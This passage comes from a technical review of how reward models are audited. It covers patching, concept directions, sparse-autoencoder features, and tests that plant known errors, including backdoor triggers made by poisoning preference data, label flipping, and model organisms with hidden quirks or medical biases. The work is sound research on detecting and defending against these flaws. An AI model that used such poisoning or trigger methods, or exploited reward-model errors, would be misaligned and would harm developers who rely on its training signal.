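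The large effects in early layers also have an explanation that doesn't involve preferences. The first layers mostly represent which words are in the text. The two responses share a prompt but use different words, so position 40 might hold "Paris" in one and "the" in the other. Replacing the first MLP's output at every position produces a mixture of the two responses that the later layers have never processed. This would probably disturb any network's reward, regardless of which layers compute quality.

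The size of the effect supports this explanation. If patching only turned the preferred response into the rejected one, the reward would fall by the gap between their rewards. That gap averages 6.4 for Skywork on helpfulness, but patching the first MLP had an effect of 30.31, nearly five times as large. Such a large change looks more like damage to the computation than the removal of a preference.

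Attribution may be large in late layers because they are close to the output, and patching effects may be large in early layers because the texts differ. The two rankings would then correlate negatively even in a network where attribution finds the right parts. This does not explain the largest patching effects on the Skywork correctness pair, which came from attention in layers 9, 11 and 14, which are neither early nor late. Those effects, of 13 to 16, were about three times the average gap, so the mixing of texts may have contributed, but they could also reflect a real role for those layers.

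Researchers studying text generators have met the same difficulty. *Weight Patching* (2026) notes that patching results are known to depend on how the researcher corrupts the input and which output they measure. It adds that a part of the network can be important to its internal states without containing the weights that implement the behaviour. For example, patching an early layer could have a large effect simply because every later layer depends on it.

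A better test would use counterfactual pairs that match token for token except in one place, such as two solutions that end in "12" and "13". Swapping outputs at the matching positions would then change little except the answer. Nadaf's library has a check for unnatural states, which by default flags any state with a Mahalanobis distance above 2. This distance measures how far a state lies from the average in units of the usual variation. The threshold suits a single number, but these models' states contain 4,096 numbers, so an ordinary state would have a distance of about 64. The check would therefore flag nearly every state unless the researcher raised the threshold.

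Nadaf's practical advice still holds because it follows from the mathematics. A component's contribution to the final sum is not the same as the effect of removing it, so a researcher who wants to make a causal claim needs an intervention. The three pairs cannot show how often attribution misleads in reward models, or that late layers are dispensable.

### Concept directions

Another method starts with a concept, such as hedging. The researcher collects pairs of responses, one with more of the concept than the other, subtracts the reward model's internal states within each pair, and averages the differences. Scaling the average to length one gives a concept direction $v$. The cosine of the angle between $v$ and the reward direction is a correlational measure of their alignment, equal to 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

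To test for a causal effect, Nadaf adds $\alpha v$ to the state for several values of $\alpha$ between −2 and 2 and plots the change in reward as a dose-response curve. On Skywork the curves were almost perfectly straight, which he takes as strong evidence that the network represents the concepts as directions. The table gives his results for Skywork, and the last column shows the slope divided by the alignment.

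| Concept | Alignment | Slope | Slope ÷ alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

The last column is almost constant, which suggests that the slope adds no information beyond the alignment. By default, the library adds the direction at the final layer. No layer comes after it, so apart from rescaling, the reward changes by $\alpha\, w_r^\top v$, which is linear in $\alpha$ for any direction, even a random one. In the two-number example, adding $\alpha(1, 0)$ raises the reward by $2\alpha$ whatever $(1, 0)$ represents. Although the experiment intervenes on the model, its result follows from the definition of the reward. Adding the direction at an early or middle layer would be a real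 test, because the effect on the reward would then depend on how the later layers process it.

It is also odd that confidence and hedging both raise Skywork's reward, since they are near opposites. Perhaps Nadaf's positive examples of each concept also shared another trait, such as better writing, and every concept direction includes some of it. Rewriting causes the same problem in behavioural tests, and RATE's double rewriting could help here too.

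In the library's behavioural tests, Skywork gave lower scores to confident, longer and sycophantic answers, although the library's concept directions for confidence, verbosity and agreement all raise the score. Nadaf suggests that the model rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery. That is possible, but the tests used only three pairs for length, two each for confidence, formatting and sycophancy, and one for repetition.

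Cohen's $d$, the measure Nadaf uses, is unstable with so few pairs. It divides the average change in reward by the standard deviation of the changes. If two pairs give changes of −5 and −4, $d$ is −6.4. If the second change is −1 instead, $d$ is −1.1. The reported $d$ of −11.92 for sycophancy on ArmoRM may therefore be so large only because the two changes were close together. Nadaf describes these tests as diagnostic and recommends at least 30 pairs for each bias.

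Nadaf also proposes experiments that he has not run. He would use the library to predict, before training a policy, which quality it will exploit, repeat the measurements on reward models from 2 billion to 340 billion parameters, and run the tests during training as an alarm. He also suggests editing the reward direction so that it no longer rewards an unwanted concept. His highest priority is to break the score down into the features of a sparse autoencoder.

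### Breaking a state into features

A concept direction requires someone to choose the concept, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its own. It is a small network that takes a state and rebuilds it from a large set of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. The hope is that each feature has one meaning that people can recognise. If $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in a given state and $d_i$ is its direction, then

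$$h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad r \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w_r^\top d_i) + \text{constant}.$$

When the autoencoder works on the final state, $w_r^\top d_i$ is the reward per unit of feature $i$. In the two-number example, the state $(0.9, -0.2)$ could consist of 0.9 units of a feature $(1, 0)$ and 0.2 units of a feature $(0, -1)$. Their rewards per unit are 2 and 1, so they contribute 1.8 and 0.2 to the reward.

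The same state can also be broken down in other ways, such as 0.7 units of $(1, 0)$ and 0.2 units of $(1, -1)$, which contribute 1.4 and 0.6 to the reward. Sparse training limits the possible breakdowns but does not always leave only one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this kind of research, lists duplicate features and features that change with the random seed among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. The equation for the reward is also approximate because the autoencoder does not rebuild the state perfectly. If an error in the reward depends on the part that is lost, no feature will show it.

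### A reward model made of features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoided the approximation by building a new reward model, SARM, whose score is a weighted sum of features. They trained a sparse autoencoder on states from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using only the last token of each sentence so that the features would describe whole sentences and not single words. They then discarded the second half of the network and attached the frozen part of the autoencoder that calculates feature strengths. Finally they trained the remaining layers and one weight per feature on preference data from the Skywork project. The reward is

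$$r = \sum_i z_i w_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The version made from the 8-billion-parameter model has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active at once.

GPT-4o labeled the features based on passages that activated them. Two features with negative weights were labeled "Derogatory and offensive" and "Harmful actions and advice", and two with positive weights were labeled "Calculations and programming" and "Ethical considerations". The sample passages don't fit these reassuring labels very well. One of the three passages for "Ethical considerations" is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A feature that raises the reward for polite closing lines could be the same kind of error as a bonus for "Hope this helps!", and a label like "Ethical considerations" would hide it.

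A feature's label describes what correlates with its activation. To test for a causal effect, Zhang and colleagues took the feature most associated with preferred responses to safety prompts and multiplied its weight by a constant. In RewardBench 2, the scores of preferred responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while the scores of all other responses hardly changed.

By the formula, changing the weight must change the score. The experiment adds evidence that the feature is active mainly in the preferred responses to safety prompts. This is less certain than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues grouped the rejected responses to safety prompts with all the responses to other prompts. If the feature also raised the scores of the rejected safety responses, the change could be hard to see in such a large group. Testing those responses separately would show whether the feature distinguishes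 safe answers from unsafe ones or merely responds to the topic.

SARM's design didn't reduce its accuracy. The larger version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork v0.2, which uses all the layers of its Llama model. With a random layer in place of the trained autoencoder, the score fell to 68.4. Nadaf found that Skywork's preference appears 90% of the way through the network, but SARM judges responses about as well with half the layers, at least after training for that purpose. The late appearance of a preference therefore doesn't show that the late layers are necessary for the judgement.

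SARM's decomposition is exact, but it describes only SARM, so it cannot explain why Skywork-V2-8B gives higher scores to triple spaces. SARM's features may also have changed meaning, because Zhang and colleagues froze the autoencoder but kept training the layers before it. They wrote the feature descriptions after this training, which helps, but the sparse training meant to give each feature one meaning used the layers' original states.

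### Features in ordinary reward models

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the states of ordinary reward models, which they had built from small Llama models and about 102,000 preference pairs on safety. To find relevant features, they compared each feature's total activity in chosen responses, $h_i^+$, with its activity in rejected ones, $h_i^-$:

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C},$$

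where $C$ is the average total activity of a feature and stops rare features from getting extreme scores. A feature with activity of 80 in chosen responses and 20 in rejected ones would have $s_i = 60/150 = 0.4$ if $C$ were 50. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top features were to safety, and 32 of them entered the next step.

The score $s_i$ is correlational, and the descriptions can again mislead. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature (score 0.59) as detecting content that engages in or promotes harmful or discriminatory material. But a positive score means the feature is more active in the chosen responses, which are mostly the safe ones. It may be active on answers that name a harm in order to refuse it. Someone who read only the description would probably get the direction of the feature's effect wrong.

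Shi and colleagues tested the 32 features by using them to select the pairs that most strongly favoured safe behaviour, reversing the labels on those pairs, and training new reward models. In the 1-billion-parameter model, reversing 0.5% of the labels, or about 500 pairs, lowered accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions from 92.3% to 83.1%. Reversing the same number at random did no harm. When they reversed 5% of the labels, again using the features to select the pairs, safety accuracy fell to 71.8%, while chat accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.3%. When they instead reversed the labels on the 5% of pairs with the largest gaps in reward, safety accuracy fell less, to 77.7%, but chat accuracy fell to 57.5%.

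This is causal evidence that the selected pairs teach a reward model about safety. But Shi and colleagues never changed the 32 features, so they haven't shown that the original reward model uses them to calculate its score. A feature could perfectly distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones without affecting the reward.

Sparse autoencoders can also describe the preference data. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) links features of preference pairs to how much a reward model memorises each pair. The model seems to memorise pairs that go against common rules of thumb about good answers more than pairs that follow them. The paper calls this result tentative, and it is correlational.

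*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) intervenes on features. It studies cases where a small change to two responses reverses the reward model's preference. In one example, a reward model correctly preferred August 2, 1776 to July 4, 1776 as the date the Declaration of Independence was signed. The preference reversed when the correct answer ended with a warning that it might be harmful or misleading and the wrong one ended with an assurance that it was helpful and safe. The paper also tests paraphrases, and triggers that an attacker has planted in the reward model.

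The method first measures which features are more active in the changed texts than in the originals, which gives correlational evidence. It then suppresses the most affected features while the reward model is scoring. In the two-number example, removing the feature $(0, -1)$ would change the state from $(0.9, -0.2)$ to $(0.9, 0)$ and the reward from 2.0 to 1.8. According to the paper, suppression substantially reduced wrong preferences on tests of harmlessness and hallucination and largely preserved performance on unchanged responses. Because suppressing the features changed the reward model's preferences, this is causal evidence that the features, or something closely tied to them, affect the score.

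However, the selected features might represent only the added phrases. A feature for the phrase "this response is safe" would be more active whenever those words appear, and suppressing it would make the reward model ignore them. This would be useful for repairing a known error, but it wouldn't show that the model has a general class of unstable features. To test for such a class, a researcher could select features using one set of phrases, then measure how suppressing them changes the model's scores for responses with added phrases that differ in wording and meaning.

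Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, proposes looking for groups of neurons that handle rare kinds of preference, on the theory that such groups get little training and are therefore easy to exploit. The plan includes patching to check whether the groups affect the reward. Liu reports no experiments, so it is still a conjecture that reward models contain such groups.

Researchers have so far mostly used these tools to examine behaviour they chose in advance, such as safety or the effect of added phrases. Wang and colleagues found a strange error in a Skywork model, the credit it gives for triple spaces, through a search that uses only text and scores. Researchers could search for unknown errors by looking for features that strongly raise the reward but respond to something nobody should want, and then confirming each one with counterfactual pairs. SARM's "Ethical considerations"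 feature would be a good place to start. Researchers could add a polite closing line to answers that have nothing to do with ethics and check whether their scores rise.

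## Planting a known error to test the instruments

The automated search by Wang and colleagues produced 17 candidate biases for Skywork-V2-8B, and ten of them passed the final test. Ten would be most of the model's biases if it has twelve in all, but only a small fraction if it has two hundred, and nobody knows the true total. A counterfactual test can confirm that a reported error exists, but it can't show how many errors an instrument missed.

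To test an instrument, researchers plant a precisely known error in a reward model, run the instrument without supplying any information about the error, and compare its output with what they planted. How much the result proves depends on how they planted the error and whether real errors resemble it.

### Three ways to plant an error

The simplest way is to add a bonus outside the network. A short program checks whether a response has some pattern, such as a numbered list, and adds a fixed amount $b$ to the score if it does:

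$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) + b\,A(y),$$

where $A(y)$ is 1 if the pattern appears and 0 otherwise. The researcher knows the rule, its size and every response it affects, and can vary $b$ to find the smallest error that an instrument detects. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, injects biases of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 into a rubric-based reward.

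However, the network that computes $R$ keeps the same weights. Attribution, patching and sparse autoencoders examine only the network, so they would give identical results for $b = 0$ and $b = 100$. An added bonus can therefore test only those instruments that work from text and scores alone.

Researchers can plant an error in a reward model's weights by training it on altered preference data. Suppose they take pairs of equally good responses, only one of which has a list, and relabel them so that the list wins 90% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the loss is lowest when a list adds $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ points to the reward. The researchers know the rule they used to label the data, but they still have to check what the network learned. It may have learned to reward line breaks, which nearly always come with lists.

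*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) shows how hard it can be to check whether a reward model has learned a planted shortcut. Its reward model has to pick the odd one out of five foods. In the training data, four of the five always come from one category, such as fruit, so the shortcut "not a fruit" is always right. On other categories, a reward model trained this way often did no better than the 20% expected by chance. That suggests it had learned the shortcut, but a model that had learned nothing general would also score about 20%. A test with four vegetables and one fruit would be sharper, because a model using the shortcut would avoid the fruit and do worse than chance.

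*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) trains a small network on 5,000 comparisons whose inputs are lists of 20 numbers. Some of the numbers are relevant and others are spurious, and a fixed transformation scrambles them together. The researchers keep the unscrambled numbers, so they can change only the spurious ones and get perfect counterfactual pairs without a rewriter. The drawback is that nothing in the experiment resembles text.

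Researchers can also fine-tune a network to follow a rule drawn at random from a family, such as small decision trees. They can train hundreds of models with different rules, so that the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of rule. Another common design treats one reward model as the truth and trains a second on its choices. This gives researchers a true score for every response, but no rule that anyone can state in words.

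### How much the automated search recovers

Wang and colleagues used the added bonus to test the first step of their search, in which a language model reads scored answers and proposes attributes. They planted three attributes that a text pattern can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and bulleted or numbered lists.

For this test, Wang and colleagues used the same reward model as both the reward model and the judge, adding $b$ for the attribute in one role and subtracting $b$ in the other. The model's own preferences then cancel, so the planted attribute is the only systematic disagreement between the two. They also added random noise to both scores to represent the effects of all other attributes.

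How often the attribute appeared in the sampled answers mattered most. The language model proposed it most reliably when a fair share of the answers had it and a fair share did not, because a small sample is then more likely to include both kinds. For example, if the language model reads six answers to a prompt, the chance that they include at least one with the attribute and one without it is 97% when half of all answers have it, but 11% when only 2% do.

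This fits what happened with triple spaces, which the search found only by varying other attributes. The recall test leaves out that variation, so it doesn't measure how often the whole search would find a rare bias.

Surprisingly, with the "Sure" opening, the language model still proposed relevant attributes when the noise was much larger than the bonus. Wang and colleagues infer that it does not strictly propose attributes that separate high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones. This is useful in a step that only has to produce candidates, since later tests discard the wrong ones. But it makes the recall figures harder to interpret, because all three planted attributes are conspicuous and well known, and the language model might propose them regardless of the scores. Repeating the test with $b = 0$ would show how often it does. Planting a less familiar attribute, such as an even number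 of sentences, would be a harder test.

Wang and colleagues ran only ten trials for each condition. If the search succeeds in eight of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 49% to 94%. Ten trials are therefore enough to distinguish good conditions from bad ones, but not to measure recall precisely.

### Preference reversals planted in the weights

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* includes a 7-billion-parameter reward model with a planted error that makes it reverse its preference when the prompt contains a trigger. Other researchers had planted the error by training the model on preference data in which they had altered 10% of the examples. Adding the trigger to pairs that the model had ranked correctly reversed its preference in 92.5% of pairs about harmlessness and 96.9% of pairs from TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers.

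To detect the reversals, the paper takes the reward model's internal states from a middle layer and uses a sparse autoencoder to express each one as 16,384 features. It averages the features over each response, takes the difference between the two responses, and trains a small classifier to distinguish triggered pairs from the originals. The classifier was 92.7% accurate on harmlessness pairs it had not seen. A classifier that used the raw internal states reached 54.3%, close to guessing. On TruthfulQA, the two classifiers reached 99.3% and 88.7%.

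These results show that the features contain clear signs of the trigger, but not that an auditor could find an unknown trigger, because the classifier learned from examples labelled by someone who already knew it. The preference had also reversed in every triggered pair in the test, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the trigger itself, regardless of its effect on the score. Testing it on triggered pairs where the preference did not reverse, or on a reward model without the planted error, would show whether it detects the trigger or the reversal.

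Averaging may also explain part of the large gap between features and raw states. Suppose one response has two tokens with states of $+1$ and $-1$, and another has two tokens with states of 0. Both raw averages are 0. A feature that responds only to positive states averages 0.5 for the first response and 0 for the second, so it distinguishes them. Almost any large set of such features would preserve information that the raw average loses, even if the features had no readable meaning. The paper reports that the advantage persists against additional baselines, and on phrases and paraphrases unlike those used for training. A comparison with the same number of random features would help show how much of the gap comes from averaging.

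The paper's method of suppressing features also worked against the trigger. Applied to the 200 features that the trigger activated most, it restored the correct preference in 95.1% of the triggered harmlessness pairs, and the model kept its correct preference in 95.6% of the untriggered ones. Subtracting a direction from the raw states restored the correct preference in only 0.8% of the triggered pairs.

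Searches of preprints found no study that plants a describable rule in a reward model, such as a bonus for lists, and measures whether internal tools can recover it. Nadaf tested his library on two released reward models and ordinary benchmark pairs. Shi and colleagues changed training labels, but they used the features to choose which labels to change, so no hidden rule was left to find with them. The best evidence about how well internal tools recover a planted rule therefore comes from language models.

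### Decision rules planted in language models

An interpretability tool can seem to work on a model when simply prompting that model would have revealed its rule. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to control for this. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or breaking a safety policy. Each input has ten named fields, such as colour or release year, and each model's rule is a random decision tree that uses one to four of these fields. They kept only models that followed their rule on more than 95% of validation examples.

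A third of the models also learned to explain their true rule, a third learned to explain a false rule based on unrelated fields, and the rest learned to give no explanation. An auditing system then received ten inputs, the model's decisions on them, and one tool's output for them. One language model wrote down a rule, and another used it to predict the audited model's decisions on 90 new inputs.

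Zhong and colleagues prove that a tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most $\sqrt{I/2}$, where $I$ is the information about the model's decision, in nats, that the tool adds to the queries and the explanation. For example, a tool that adds 0.02 nats can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. Accuracy cannot rise at all if the tool only repeats what the model would have output.

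The table gives percent accuracy on new inputs. The last column measures how well the auditing system named the fields in the rule, for models that give no explanation.

| Information added to the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation | Fields named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
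| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
| Vote among decision trees (no language model) | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 68.0 |

Asking the model to explain its decision worked best when the explanation was true and worst when it was false. Of the internal tools, only gradients and relevance patching gave consistent gains. Gradients measure how much a small change in each field would alter the decision, and relevance patching is a related way of tracing the decision back to the fields. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing (which maps the features that lead to an output) gave no reliable benefit.

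The successful tools are not much more accurate than the method in the last row, which uses no internal information. That method finds decision trees that fit the ten known decisions and takes a majority vote. Its accuracy is close to that of gradients, and relevance patching beats it by 2.6, 3.1 and 0.2 points. The vote has an unfair advantage because it assumes that the rule is a decision tree, which a real auditor wouldn't know. But its results show that a sensible guess about the kind of rule can improve accuracy nearly as much as access to the weights. Relevance patching has a clearer lead in naming the right fields. With rules of four fields, no method got much above 60% accuracy, partly because the auditing system also had to work out the exact thresholds.

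Zhong and colleagues then examined why the other tools failed. In the car-purchase models, whether a field belonged to the rule explained 56% of the variation in its relevance patching score. For the logit lens, it explained only 2%, while the identity of the field explained 47%. A tool like the logit lens may highlight the car's colour in every model, including those that ignore colour. They also had an AI coding agent try to improve the auditing system for about 25 hours. After 78 experiments, the agent's best version reached 82.7% accuracy on the car-purchase models, compared with 80.7% for the original system with relevance patching, and the agent had found no new source of information.

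Gradients are easy to use on a reward model because its score can replace the yes-or-no decision. But finding an error in a reward model is probably harder than Pando's task. A Pando rule determines the whole decision and refers to named fields, whereas an unwanted bonus is a small part of a large judgement about free text. Zhong and colleagues similarly argue that, in auditing generally, tools that fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a harder one.

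### Whether the planting method changes the result

Researchers call a model with a deliberately trained flaw a "model organism", by analogy with the mice and flies used in biology. They usually make one by further training a finished model on examples of the flaw. A real error more often arises during the main training, among thousands of examples that teach other things.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether this difference matters. They gave language models of about 1 billion parameters one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods for each quirk, six that start from a finished model and one that adds the quirk to the preference data used in the model's original training. They adjusted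 the training so that, with a few exceptions, models with the same quirk showed it equally often to within 6 percentage points.

They altered the preference data differently for each topic. For Italian food they rewrote responses, for submarines they added pairs from other datasets, and for cakes they generated new pairs. They also describe reversing labels. All four methods would work on reward model data.

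Their main tool was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. The auditing system used its answers to identify the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The rate was only 10.8% for models whose quirk came from the original preference training, and 16.3% for models that learned the quirk only by imitating the outputs of another quirky model with a different architecture. The quirk was just as visible in these models' behaviour, so the tool's success depended heavily on how the models had acquired it.

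Other changes had less predictable effects. Mixing unrelated data into training made the quirk harder to find in two of eight comparisons, made it easier in two, and made little difference in four. For the submarine quirk, models trained on generated pairs were generally harder to interpret than those trained on pairs from existing datasets. Shuffling the training data had little effect, but the researchers tested this only on the cake quirk, which the tools rarely found anyway.

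Part of the effect probably arises because, in the main tests, the tools read the difference between the quirky model and the model it came from. If a quirk arrives during the original preference training, that difference presumably also includes everything else the model learned in that training. This explanation is supported by the activation oracle's results on the Italian-food models, where its success was roughly the same for every training method when it read the models without a comparison. Even if the explanation is right, the easy tests would still be a poor guide to real audits, because an auditor of a real model often has no clean copy to compare it with.

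Errors can be planted more realistically in reward models with little effort, because these models usually learn from preference data in one main stage and some of that data is public. A researcher can train two reward models from the same starting point, one on the original data and one on an altered version. This would imitate how a real error arises, and the model trained on the original data would provide a clean comparison.

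### Whether the test model still works

Planting an error can also damage the rest of the model. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two models from the Lottery that held the false beliefs about cakes equally strongly, but one of them kept repeating itself in ordinary conversation. A tool's success or failure on a model damaged in this way may have little to do with the planted belief.

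One proposal sets three criteria for a valid test model. The model should show the planted behaviour when it is supposed to and not otherwise. It should keep the knowledge and conversational ability of the model it came from. Its reasoning and internal states should show no obvious signs of the extra training.

Pando's models have problems by these criteria. Wang, Bau and Wallace examined 80 of the car-purchase models that learned to give no explanation. Compared with the original Gemma model, these models scored 85.7% on conversational quality and 46.7% on how natural their reasoning looked. Retraining them on the same rules with direct preference optimisation recovered much of the loss. The logit lens's ability to reveal a model's rule improved most in the models whose knowledge and conversation improved most. Some of Pando's negative results may therefore reflect damage to the models as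 well as weaknesses in the tools.

The same researchers trained three biases into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that answered medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, and choosing low doses for Asian patients. The training data included matching cases without the triggering detail, so that each bias would appear only when its trigger was present. Direct preference optimisation again did less damage than training on example answers. Mixing in ordinary conversations, which others had recommended for hiding traces of the training, made the reasoning look less natural in all six comparisons.

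A simple repair is to average the trained weights with the original ones:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}.$$

In one model with the age bias, $q = 0.8$ left the bias about as strong as before, but at $q = 0.6$ or less it became too weak for the test. As $q$ fell, medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning moved back towards the original model's levels.

Wang, Bau and Wallace argue that these criteria predict how well tools will find the planted behaviour, but their medical models give mixed support. An automated auditor examined 163 versions with a sufficiently strong bias. Among the models biased by race, those with higher medical accuracy revealed more about the bias to an internal tool (correlation 0.49). Among those biased by gender, models with better conversational ability revealed less (correlation −0.40). The researchers describe this evidence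 as correlational. The criteria are still worth applying because a broken model is a poor substitute for a working one, but meeting them doesn't reliably make a test harder or easier.

The reward model with the planted trigger scores 41.8% on RewardBench 2, compared with 87.0% for Skywork-V2-8B in the same paper. The planting may not have caused the gap, since the model is also older, but with a gap this large there is little reason to assume that a method that works on this model will work on a current one. A good test would use a strong reward model and check that the planting hardly changes its benchmark accuracy or its scores for responses without the planted attribute.

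### Scoring what an instrument reports

Recall is the share of planted errors that an instrument finds. Wang and colleagues found that recall depends on how common the attribute is, and Szablewski and colleagues found that success depends on the training method. A single figure averages over these differences, so it is more useful to report recall separately for rare and common attributes, large and small bonuses, and different ways of planting the errors.

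An instrument that lists a hundred attributes for every reward model will also have high recall, because it will find many planted errors, but it will be useless. Researchers therefore have to count false alarms. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 language models with planted triggers, scores each method on whether it recovers the trigger and also examines false detections. Szablewski and colleagues estimated false alarms by checking the results for one quirk against the descriptions of the others. For example, if a tool seems to find submarines in a model trained on Italian food, that is a false alarm.

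Counting false alarms is harder in a reward model because it already has real errors. If a researcher plants a bonus for lists and the instrument flags a bias towards triple spaces, that bias may be real. It helps to run the instrument before and after planting the error, since a bias flagged both times did not come from the planted error. Researchers can then use counterfactual pairs to check whether each unexpected bias is real.

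False alarms also matter more when the error is rare. The classifier for planted reversals was 92.7% accurate on a test in which about half the pairs had the trigger. Suppose it is equally accurate on pairs with and without the trigger, and that one prompt in a thousand has the trigger. In 100,000 prompts, it would catch about 93 of the 100 triggers and raise about 7,300 false alarms, so about one alarm in 80 would be right.

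An instrument can also find an error and describe it badly. Pando's last column is an F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of reported fields that belong to the rule, with recall $Q$, the share of the rule's fields that the report includes:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q}.$$

If a rule uses three fields, a report that lists two of them and one wrong field has $P = Q = 2/3$, and its score is also 2/3. A report that lists all ten fields has $P = 0.3$ and $Q = 1$, and its score is only 0.46.

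A description of a planted error needs to say when the rule applies as well as which attribute it affects. Suppose researchers plant a bonus for lists that applies only to requests for how-to guides, which make up 10% of the test prompts. The description "lists raise the score" correctly predicts the planted effect on only those 10%, while "lists have no effect" is right on the other 90% but misses the error completely. Researchers should therefore score the predictions separately on prompts where the rule applies and on prompts where it doesn't. Each of these two descriptions will then be right on every prompt in one group and wrong on every prompt in the other, and only the full rule will do well on both.

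An explanation can predict which response a reward model prefers without identifying the cause of that preference. For the reward model FsfairX, explanations from the best version of *RewardExplainer* predicted preferences with 91.6% accuracy, but only 48% of them passed both counterfactual tests. The explainer is told which response scored higher before it writes, so its explanation may reveal the answer just by describing something in that response. If researchers planted a rule in the reward model, they could compare the explanation with that rule.

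## Tracing an error to the preference data or the base model

Researchers know where a planted error came from, but a real error could have entered at several points, and they can't tell which from the scores alone. Suppose a reward model gives extra credit for length. The annotators may have liked long answers, or they may have cared only about correctness, but the correct answer in each pair was usually the longer one. Or the base model, the language model the developer turned into the reward model, may have already associated length with quality, and the preference data never corrected this.

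Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe a preference dataset as the product of three steps:

$$P(x, y_A, y_B, c) = P(x)\; P(y_A, y_B \mid x)\; P(c \mid x, y_A, y_B).$$

Someone writes a prompt $x$, language models usually write the responses $y_A$ and $y_B$, and an annotator makes a choice $c$. The responses limit what can be learned from the choice. If both responses in every pair are polite, the choices contain no information about whether people value politeness. The formula does not include the base model.

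If annotators preferred longer answers for their length alone, the reward model learned their preference accurately, and more labels from the same people would reinforce it. If they wanted correct answers, their labels were right but the model learned the wrong rule from them.

### Wrong rules from correct labels

Researchers studied the second case in simulated robots before they studied it in language models. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) trained small reward networks on 52,326 comparisons of robot movements, which a program had labelled using a known true reward. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

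| Task | Reward network's test accuracy (%) | Success with learned reward (%) | Success with true reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

In the feeding task, nearly all the movements in the data approached the patient's mouth from the front. Signed distance counts a spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth as $+10$ and one 10 cm behind it as $-10$. A reward for lower distance and a reward for lower signed distance rank all positions in front of the mouth identically. But the reward for lower signed distance keeps rising as the spoon passes the mouth, and the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

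The learned reward gave this policy 277 points and the successful one 124, so the failure came from the reward, not from a weak search for a good policy. Tien and colleagues call the problem causal confusion, meaning that the network relies on something that accompanies the cause of a preference instead of the cause itself.

Further experiments varied the reward network's inputs and the reliability of the labels. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot's performance. Hiding the food particles from the reward network in the feeding task cut success from 97% to 4%, although a policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time with the same limited inputs. A reward model for text has a similar problem when annotators look up a fact it cannot check.

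Noisy labels also made the policies much worse, though test accuracy stayed high. Measured by EPIC distance, rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward on the training movements than rewards learned from clean labels, but further from it on the movements the policies later made.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) studies the problem as "reward confusion". According to *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), researchers have mostly explored it in language models through length and formatting. Several newer methods, including those in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) and *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), try during training to separate the features that cause a preference from those that merely occur alongside them. In *Debiasing Reward Models by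 Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that a learner can in theory recover the intended factors from data. Their proof assumes a model of how intended and spurious factors produce text, which real preference data may not fit.

### Describing what annotators preferred

Tien and colleagues knew the true reward, but a researcher working with human labels first has to find out what the annotators preferred. Movva and colleagues do this without a list of suspected attributes.

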